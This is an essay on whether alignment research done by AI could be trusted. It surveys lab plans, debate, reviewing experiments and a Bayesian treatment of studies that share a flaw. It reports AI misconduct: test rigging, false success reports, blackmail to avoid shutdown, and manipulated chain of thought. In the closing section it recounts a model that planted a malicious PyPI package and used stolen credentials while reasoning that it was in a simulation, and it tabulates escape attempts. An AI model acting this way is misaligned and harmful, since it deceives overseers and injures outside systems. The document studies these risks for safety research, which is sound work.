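# What Evidence Would Justify Trusting That AI-Automated Research Had Solved Alignment?

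## What have AI companies proposed, and what did they say would show it had worked?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. Developers currently work towards this mostly by having people, or other AI models applying written rules, grade a model's behaviour. Training then strengthens whatever scored well. This depends heavily on the graders being able to tell good behaviour from bad. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's head of alignment and its chief scientist, argued that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They concluded that existing methods would not work for superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

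AI companies have proposed automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of finding out how to align AI systems. AI labour is cheap and plentiful, and safety research at a human pace may fall behind because AI already speeds up the building of stronger models.

The idea is that people first align an AI researcher whose work they can still follow. It helps them align a somewhat stronger successor, which helps with the next, and so on up to systems that no human could align directly. Small doubts about each step compound. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of succeeding, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60%. Real steps are probably not independent, partly because an AI might be scheming, which means strategically pursuing a goal that it hides from its developers. A scheming AI researcher could do excellent work wherever someone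 checks it and sabotage the part that shapes its successor's goals.

At some link, humans stop meaningfully checking the AI's safety research and rely on it. That point is the handoff. Nobody has to announce it; it can arrive by default once the AI produces more than its reviewers can read. A developer approaching it might be asked to trust any of these:

- **The AI researcher.** Is it honest, and is it really trying to solve the problem?
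- **A particular result.** Does this training method in fact reduce deception, say?
- **The verdict that the next system is safe.** Taking everything together, should the company deploy it?

It is easy to confuse whether a researcher is honest, whether a result is valid, and whether the overall verdict is safe. An honest researcher can be wrong, and a dishonest one can produce a valid result that others confirm by rerunning the experiment. Even many valid results may not justify the verdict, because it also covers situations that nobody tested.

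### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It first aimed to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step. OpenAI described three things it would have to do to align that first researcher.

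The team would first develop a training method that scales. AI systems would help people grade tasks that were too hard for them to grade alone, an approach called scalable oversight. The team also wanted to understand and control how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks that people could not supervise even with help. Success would show that developers can produce a usable training signal on hard tasks. It would not show what the model had learned from that signal, because a model whose goal is good research behaves the same as one whose goal is high grades as long as the grades are accurate.

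The next step was validation, which consisted of an automated search for bad behaviour and another for worrying structures inside the model. The second search is a form of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. A search of this kind can prove that a fault exists, but if it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

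The stress test addresses that weakness. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and measure what share its methods caught. If they caught all of 60 planted models, the team could say with 95% confidence that the methods miss fewer than about 5% of similar models. But researchers plant misalignment on purpose, in models they can handle, and a goal that arises by accident in a stronger system may look quite different. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote, where they wrote that present methods also assume models cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training, and that this assumption could fail later.

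The announcement gives no test score or tolerable failure rate that would have counted as success. The closest it comes to a criterion is another footnote, which says that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. So the standard was expert agreement, which is informative only if experts can judge such work correctly.

The plan never got a fair test. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the computing power it was promised.

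OpenAI has kept the central idea, though. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also be an alignment researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, relayed the company's estimate that AI agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. People still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

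On the same day, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intended route in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants increasingly automated research to produce new alignment methods and build up safety cases for more capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Pachocki also wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, but he does not say how strict those bars should be.

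Pachocki acknowledges in his essay that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he does not expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until there is one, empirical checks are arguably more important than the alignment methods themselves. OpenAI's main check has been to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company has avoided training on that text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this works less and less well, because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. OpenAI's best way to check an automated researcher is therefore getting weaker in the same years in which the company plans to build one. Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep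 scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Leike's smaller target

Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has held to a more modest version of the goal, which he called a "minimal viable product" for alignment in 2022. He restated it in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*, where he wrote that researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. In his view, they do not need to align a superintelligence themselves.

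Leike argues that alignment researchers can understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it works in the field they know best. If humans could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, he reasons, an automated researcher of equal ability could too, and it would have far more time. He also sees the transition as gradual, since Claude already writes nearly all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts. He thinks safeguards can therefore improve along with the models.

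This argument rests on the large assumption that humans could solve the problem in a reasonable time. Perhaps they could not, and then an equally able AI might not either. The argument also depends on the AI researcher staying near human ability, because people need to understand its work to trust it, and they can only count on understanding it while its ability is close to theirs. Leike agrees that the situation changes beyond that point. He writes that once people cannot follow a model's actions, improving it would feel like optimising against a test that they can neither look at nor fully trust, and he calls this the unsolved hard part of the problem.

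He also concedes that alignment research is itself a "hard fuzzy task", one without clear right answers, and that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite much effort. His workaround is to pick the parts of alignment where progress can be measured numerically, or to write a grading scheme and refine it until it is hard to cheat. To judge finished models, he relies on automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model and another scores the outcome. He reports large improvements on that measure during 2025, and calls it very imperfect but the best available. He gives no score at which his team would trust an automated researcher more than it trusts itself.

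A reader commenting on the post raises a different concern. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spot. Research also involves judgement calls throughout, from how to structure code to which result looks worth plotting, so nobody can isolate them and check them separately. This seems to me an accurate description of the risk, though its size is an empirical question.

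### Anthropic's plans and its experiments

Anthropic has said that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, the company might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has concentrated on gaining more time for such work and letting outsiders watch it. In September, Amodei (2026) committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they could help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

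Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation and some steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

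These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they don't provide a criterion for trust. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph announcing the delay, in which Amodei says that Anthropic now requires a higher standard of alignment and security. He names no test or score that would meet this standard, so the company has to judge whether it has been met. Amodei also wants governments to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but someone would again have to decide how much safety is enough for a given level of capability.

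Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the proposed time is anywhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he wrote that it will take more than a year or two to reach high confidence in a way to align superintelligence, even accounting for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

Anthropic's experiments are more concrete than its plans. Wen and colleagues described an early one in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an Anthropic article that Fred Talks (2026), an online digest, reprinted. They asked copies of Claude to find better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising superintelligence. Their metric was the "performance gap recovered":

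(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best achievable score − weak teacher's score)

Here the student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels, and the best achievable score is what the same model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of work, while the Claude team reached 0.97. But when Wen and colleagues tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model far larger than those used in the search, they found no statistically significant improvement.

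The August 2026 experiment was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). For each failure, they had five AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix it in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

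The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that the new training had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so that an AI researcher could not score well by neglecting one test. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. Methods that damaged general abilities, such as mathematics or following instructions, also scored zero.

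Benchmarks like these are proxies for alignment, which nobody can measure directly. The AI may improve the proxy without changing the underlying behaviour, so Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the AI researchers. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool that plays out adversarial conversations, and tried the methods on larger models. Petri is the cleanest of these checks because the team didn't use it to select anything, whereas they used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to carry forward.

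By Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and nearly all the Petri comparisons improved too. The gains also persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the AI researchers optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods, producing 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's most striking result was on deception, where Claude closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Claude's figure is the average of its best methods over several runs, while the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Against the best human proposal, Anthropic puts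 Claude's advantage at 20%.

Even the fairer comparison favours the AI. The humans submitted an idea and never saw its score, whereas the AI researchers could revise after every score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed. The AI's figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They read the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest, with humans building the tests, AI searching for methods and humans refining what it finds.

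Most of the safeguards in this experiment were meant to let people trust a result without assuming that the AI researchers were honest. The AI researchers had to write up each method before seeing its score, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards. A separate program did the scoring, and a monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts. A review of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts at cheating in 39 of them. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

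In a part of the work that comes closer to the chain itself, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had gone through most of its normal alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least where benchmarks already define the failure. Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist. The methods were mostly refinements of published ones, which is still some distance from solving a problem for which no technique yet works. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used a single known technique.

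### Google DeepMind and debate

The Anthropic experiments avoid the hardest case because they use problems that a benchmark can score. Google DeepMind has put more of its effort into the case where no such score exists and a weaker judge must assess a stronger system's work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues set out the company's approach, which has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI help to supervise it. The second is to treat the model as a possibly hostile insider, with monitoring and restricted access, so that a failure of training does less harm. Their demanding ideal is supervision about as good as a human could provide if they understood all the AI's reasons for its output and had time to think them over. They only outline how the pieces might combine into a safety case.

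Debate is one of their main candidates for approaching that ideal. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. Two equally strong AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, taking turns and attacking each other's claims. A weaker judge, human or AI, then picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each side gains by exposing the other's errors.

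Suppose one debater defends a thousand-step proof that is too long for the judge to read. The other debater names the half that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, and after about ten rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge can check. The hope is that lying is harder than catching a lie. In Irving and colleagues' formal version, a judge with limited computing power who listens to one untrusted adviser can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. The same judge watching two debaters who play perfectly can solve problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes questions such as who wins a long board game if both players make the best possible moves.

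The case for debate depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument, but real debaters do not play perfectly. A dishonest debater may build an argument so sprawling that its opponent knows something is wrong but cannot say where. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, one AI breaks the question into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. They proved that the honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in those probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. It is not known whether arguments about a real system's alignment are stable in this sense.

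Experiments give debate moderate support. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge stronger ones on a range of tasks. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also clearly helped judges do better than they did answering alone when the debaters could read a passage the judges could not, but the results were mixed when the debaters' advantage was greater skill. Humans reviewing an alignment proposal from a more capable AI would mainly face the skill problem, since they can usually read the whole proposal.

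## Could experts tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one?

OpenAI counted convincing the research community as part of solving alignment, and debate depends on a judge who picks the right winner. Both rely on people being able to recognise good alignment research, even if they could not have produced it.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike defended this assumption while at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Most computer scientists believe a formal version, P ≠ NP, which implies that solutions to a large class of problems are easy to check but hard to find. If alignment research is similar, people can leave most of the research to AI and spend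 their time checking it.

Leike's evidence about research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong. Quick review therefore gives some information about which papers meet the field's standards, which is roughly all Leike claims, but a decision to deploy depends on whether the results are true.

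Leike adds that if people could not evaluate alignment research, a human who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. But people may be more likely to accept a wrong solution than to reject a correct one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Mathematics has unusually strict standards of proof, while most arguments about alignment are informal.

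Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, has long taken Leike's side. In his experience, a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Software security looks like a counterexample, because an attacker can hide one hole anywhere in the code while a reviewer has to search all of it. Christiano's answer is to have an AI search for holes and people check only the ones it reports, which is usually easy. Leike cites an early result in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. But if the AI reports no holes, the reviewer still does not know whether the code is sound or the AI missed something.

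John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives Christiano's view almost no chance of being right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers household products such as his refrigerator, keyboard and carpet. He thinks that anyone who researched one of these in depth would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways that buyers did not know to look for and manufacturers therefore had no reason to fix. He expects delegated alignment work to have similar unnoticed flaws. Even after a failure, the cause may be unclear. If a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that their company can launch only once, and it fails, the worker who made a single connector may never learn whether that part was at fault. Wentworth does not expect outsourcing most alignment work to AI to succeed, but he still gives it a significant chance.

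Someone on Leike's side can grant all of this about the refrigerator and still say that buying it was sensible, because the buyer could not have built a better one. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Leike and Christiano compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing, while Wentworth asks whether the checking is good enough. For most purchases the comparison matters more, because a mediocre refrigerator still keeps food cold. For a superintelligence, the quality of the checking matters far more, because reviewers may not survive accepting a bad proposal, whereas they lose little by rejecting many good ones if AI can easily produce more.

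Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI output were decisive enough to save the world, humans could not make it safe by checking it first. He reasons that a plan better than any humans could devise would rely on facts they do not know, so they could not work out all its effects in advance. They could do so only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. He also thinks the field of AI safety could not recognise real progress if it occurred.

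Christiano thinks the claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. People often understand discoveries they could not have made. Physicists who would never have come up with general relativity can follow the theory and test its predictions. A new training method is closer to a theory than to a plan of action, since people can try it on small models before relying on it. But the decision to deploy a superintelligence resembles Yudkowsky's case, because its safety depends on everything the system does afterward.

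Both sides agree that checking is harder when the author wants to deceive. Leike gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which an attacker can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who does not know of this trick will miss it. He also concedes that reviewers cannot safely test code by running it if it might be malicious, and that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

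An AI that aims only at approval is a problem even if it has no wish to deceive. Suppose that a million possible proposals would persuade a careful reviewer, and that a thousand of them would work. An AI that picked at random from the million would hand over a working proposal about once in a thousand tries, and the reviewer could not tell which one it was. These numbers are invented, and fewer proposals would persuade a better reviewer. The calculation does not apply to human research because most human researchers are trying to find out what works, and their colleagues have good reason to believe that they are.

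### Judging the work and judging the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating research. Reviewers can judge the output, by reading a paper and checking its claims, or the process that produced it, by asking who wrote it, how, and with what motives. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

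This weakens the argument that people who could solve alignment themselves must be able to recognise a solution. They may well recognise one written by a colleague who they know is trying to solve the problem, but they often lack evidence that an AI is trying, so they have to read its work more critically. Carlsmith also notes that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which makes it unclear whose approval should count.

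He is still fairly hopeful, because he thinks some kinds of research are much easier to judge than others. Here he assumes the AI is not scheming, and he asks only for work as good as that of top human experts. Research is easiest to judge when the goal is to improve a number, as in Anthropic's benchmark-scored experiments. A reviewer still has to ask whether the number measures the right thing, but can easily see whether it went up.

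Much alignment research is more like what Carlsmith calls normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but physicists and biologists have a good record of settling them through experiment and mathematics. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can quickly rerun a model as often as they like, change its training and examine its internals. When one team found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave well outside coding, other teams could repeat the experiment and vary it. Alignment researchers also won't be the only people learning to evaluate this sort of work, because companies that want AI to do biology have to learn it too.

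Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which reviewers can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, as people do in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. They have no test to run or proof to check before they need the answer. Identifying new ways an AI might become dangerous often counts as conceptual research, and so does putting together an overall safety case. Relativity would not count, however deep the idea, because physicists could test it. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields than in fields where they can test or prove claims.

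He proposes using research that people can judge to improve how they judge research that they can't. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure which kinds of AI help enable those people to catch the mistakes. AI researchers could run thousands of such experiments, and developers could apply the best methods to conceptual alignment work.

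This plan is good as far as it goes, but it shares a weakness with OpenAI's stress test, because errors that nobody planted may be harder to catch. The stakes also differ from those in other sciences. Carlsmith points out that a company can retry a failed training run but may not get a second attempt after trusting a flawed safety case. Even justifying trust in the first automated alignment researcher takes conceptual work, because it requires combining very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

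### How honest researchers could still mislead

A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute thinks this last step could fail badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which each generation of automated researchers helps estimate the probability that the next is not scheming. The team worries that everyone could work in good faith and still arrive confidently at a wrong estimate. They set aside sabotage by the researchers, and also the case where nobody finds a solution, because the developers would then at least know they had failed.

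The argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people recognise a bus in a picture at once, though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus. It is much harder to judge how much evidence an honesty test on today's model provides about whether a future model will scheme. Testing for scheming directly would mean giving a possibly misaligned AI the chance to do serious harm, so developers have to use indirect tests and judge how informative they are.

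Human scientists make such judgements badly too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and dropped the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Science usually recovers from mistakes because later work exposes them. In alignment, deploying a misaligned system could be what exposes the mistake.

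Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect research mistakes made by AI systems to be harder to spot than those made by humans. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. More such training could therefore make the remaining errors harder to find, even without any intent to deceive. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to the model being tested. AI systems may later invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect every study that used it.

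Some of the less subtle failures already occur. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misreport their work when they can't do it, but not that the errors get past careful reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument about future research is plausible but mostly a prediction.

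Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of combining evidence with ten imagined papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all of which rely on the same theory of how models behave. They give no numbers, so suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model is scheming. A safe model always passes each study, and a scheming one passes half the time. The new model passes all ten.

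If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass them all with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is scheming is now

(0.5 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.5 × 1/1,024 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes every study pass regardless. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 10.1%, and the calculation becomes

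(0.5 × 0.101) ÷ (0.5 × 0.101 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

The remaining risk is about ninety times higher, even though no study was done badly and the results are the same. Another thousand studies built on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, because almost all of the risk comes from the flaw they share. Splitting the ten studies evenly between two theories would help much more, lowering the risk to about 1.6% if each theory had an independent 10% chance of such a flaw.

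In practice the developer would have to estimate that 10%. Copies of one model may share blind spots, human reviewers share biases of their own, and some assumptions are so widespread that nobody writes them down. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed models could not do this would become unreliable at once. An AI could pick out the few studies that matter most, which would simplify the calculation, but the developer would then have to trust the AI's choice. Debate does not yet solve this either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety verdict has to combine many uncertain and related probabilities.

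### Safety cases and outside reviewers

In a safety case, the developer states a top-level claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe in a particular use, and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Experts can then dispute a specific step or point out that two claims rest on the same assumption. Some safety engineers also draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of one claim depends on others. A safety case is still a form of expert sign-off, because people have to choose the probabilities and decide whether anything is missing.

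*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The first three are that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. The fourth, deference, is intended for much more powerful systems, and the developer relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers that the system is safe.

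Deference is reasonable in principle, as when patients rely on surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow. But a developer who defers is examining the adviser instead of the research, which is almost entirely what Carlsmith would call judging the process. The developer also needs evidence that the adviser is credible. If another AI endorsed the adviser, the developer would need a reason to trust that AI too. The adviser's record on questions that people could check would help only if the adviser were similarly reliable on questions they couldn't.

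Human reviewers from outside the company can at least reduce its influence over the verdict. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which is useful because people who see only a finished safety case cannot easily tell what it leaves out.

But if evaluators rely on evidence that the company keeps confidential, other experts cannot fully check their reasoning and have to rely partly on the evaluators' reputation. Some claims are also easier to review than others. An evaluator can check a claim about coding ability against tasks with clear measures of success, but a reviewer asked whether a new training method had made a model trustworthy would have no comparable measure, even with more access.

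### Testing the reviewers

Nobody yet knows how often expert review of AI-produced alignment research would miss a serious error. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could begin to measure this, using problems that are hard for the reviewer but have answers known to the experimenter. Some of these problems could come from work that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot. Non-specialists would review the work with different kinds of AI help, and the experimenters would compare their judgments with the specialist's to see which kind of help made them most accurate.

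Another source is finished research whose results appeared after the AI's training data ends. Experimenters would give the AI the project's early documents, meeting notes and code, ask it to continue the work, and compare its decisions with the original team's. They could also give the project to non-experts working with AI, and vary how the team is organized and how it reviews work to see which arrangements reach the correct result.

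In a more adversarial version, one team would prompt an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, also with AI help, would try to find them. This would show which kinds of error survive which kinds of review. To address the problem of shared assumptions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI systems can predict sets of related events without treating them as independent. They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. A separate AI would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies, and its accuracy would show how much they had preserved.

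These tests are worth running, since even a rough estimate of the rate of missed errors would be better than none. They are most informative about research that people have already done or errors that someone thought to plant, so a good result would be weaker evidence about superhuman work. The supply of projects that a model has not seen in training is also limited. There are more such projects for older models, because more research has appeared since their training data ended, but those models are weaker than the ones developers most need to test.

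## Would a good record on weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones?

A developer that cannot judge a new alignment method directly can still check how well its methods have worked so far. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the methods that kept the last one aligned should mostly work on the new one. When a method stops working, the first failures should be minor and should appear in a system that people can still correct, so the developer can fix the method before the next step. No system would have to align one far smarter than itself. This argument depends on the steps staying small and the failures being visible.

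### The record so far

Leike's optimism in January 2026 came largely from watching this happen. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. One worry was that this training would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own, and the first heavily trained models looked bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, but he says in *Alignment is not solved* that it did not age well.

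In automated audits, each new Claude model behaved better than the one before. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period. Leike was most struck by how little work it took. To deal with agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail, Anthropic added some example data, some training tasks and some synthetic data for the model that scores behaviour. The measured rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

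A model that notices it is being tested might behave well only during the test. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internals to estimate the size of this effect, and it removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 prone to suspecting tests. If the good scores had depended on that suspicion, misbehaviour should have risen. Instead, the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Other parts of its training may have contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the dataset, but it is evidence that the improvement didn't come entirely from the model suspecting tests.

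Leike still calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives the same warning using a scale from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder. Training away faults that are easy to detect belongs at the steam-engine level. We would expect early success at it even if alignment as a whole were as hard as Apollo, so that success does little to rule out the harder case.

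More recent evidence is less reassuring. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to get into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found a disposable email service, registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were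 real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of anything this severe. It has since built simulated scenarios based on the incidents and run them on eight models, listed here roughly from older to newer:

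| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out of a closed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Break-out attempts mostly decline, as Leike would hope, but severely harmful actions do not. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, took such actions more often than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because its auditing system tries to provoke misbehaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and in these tests they were right. The results are therefore weak evidence of how either model would behave if it made the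 same judgement and was wrong, and better statistics would not fix that.

Mythos 5 shows how coarse an audit score can be. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded only giving up honestly. The version without this practice scored slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers the release a mistake.

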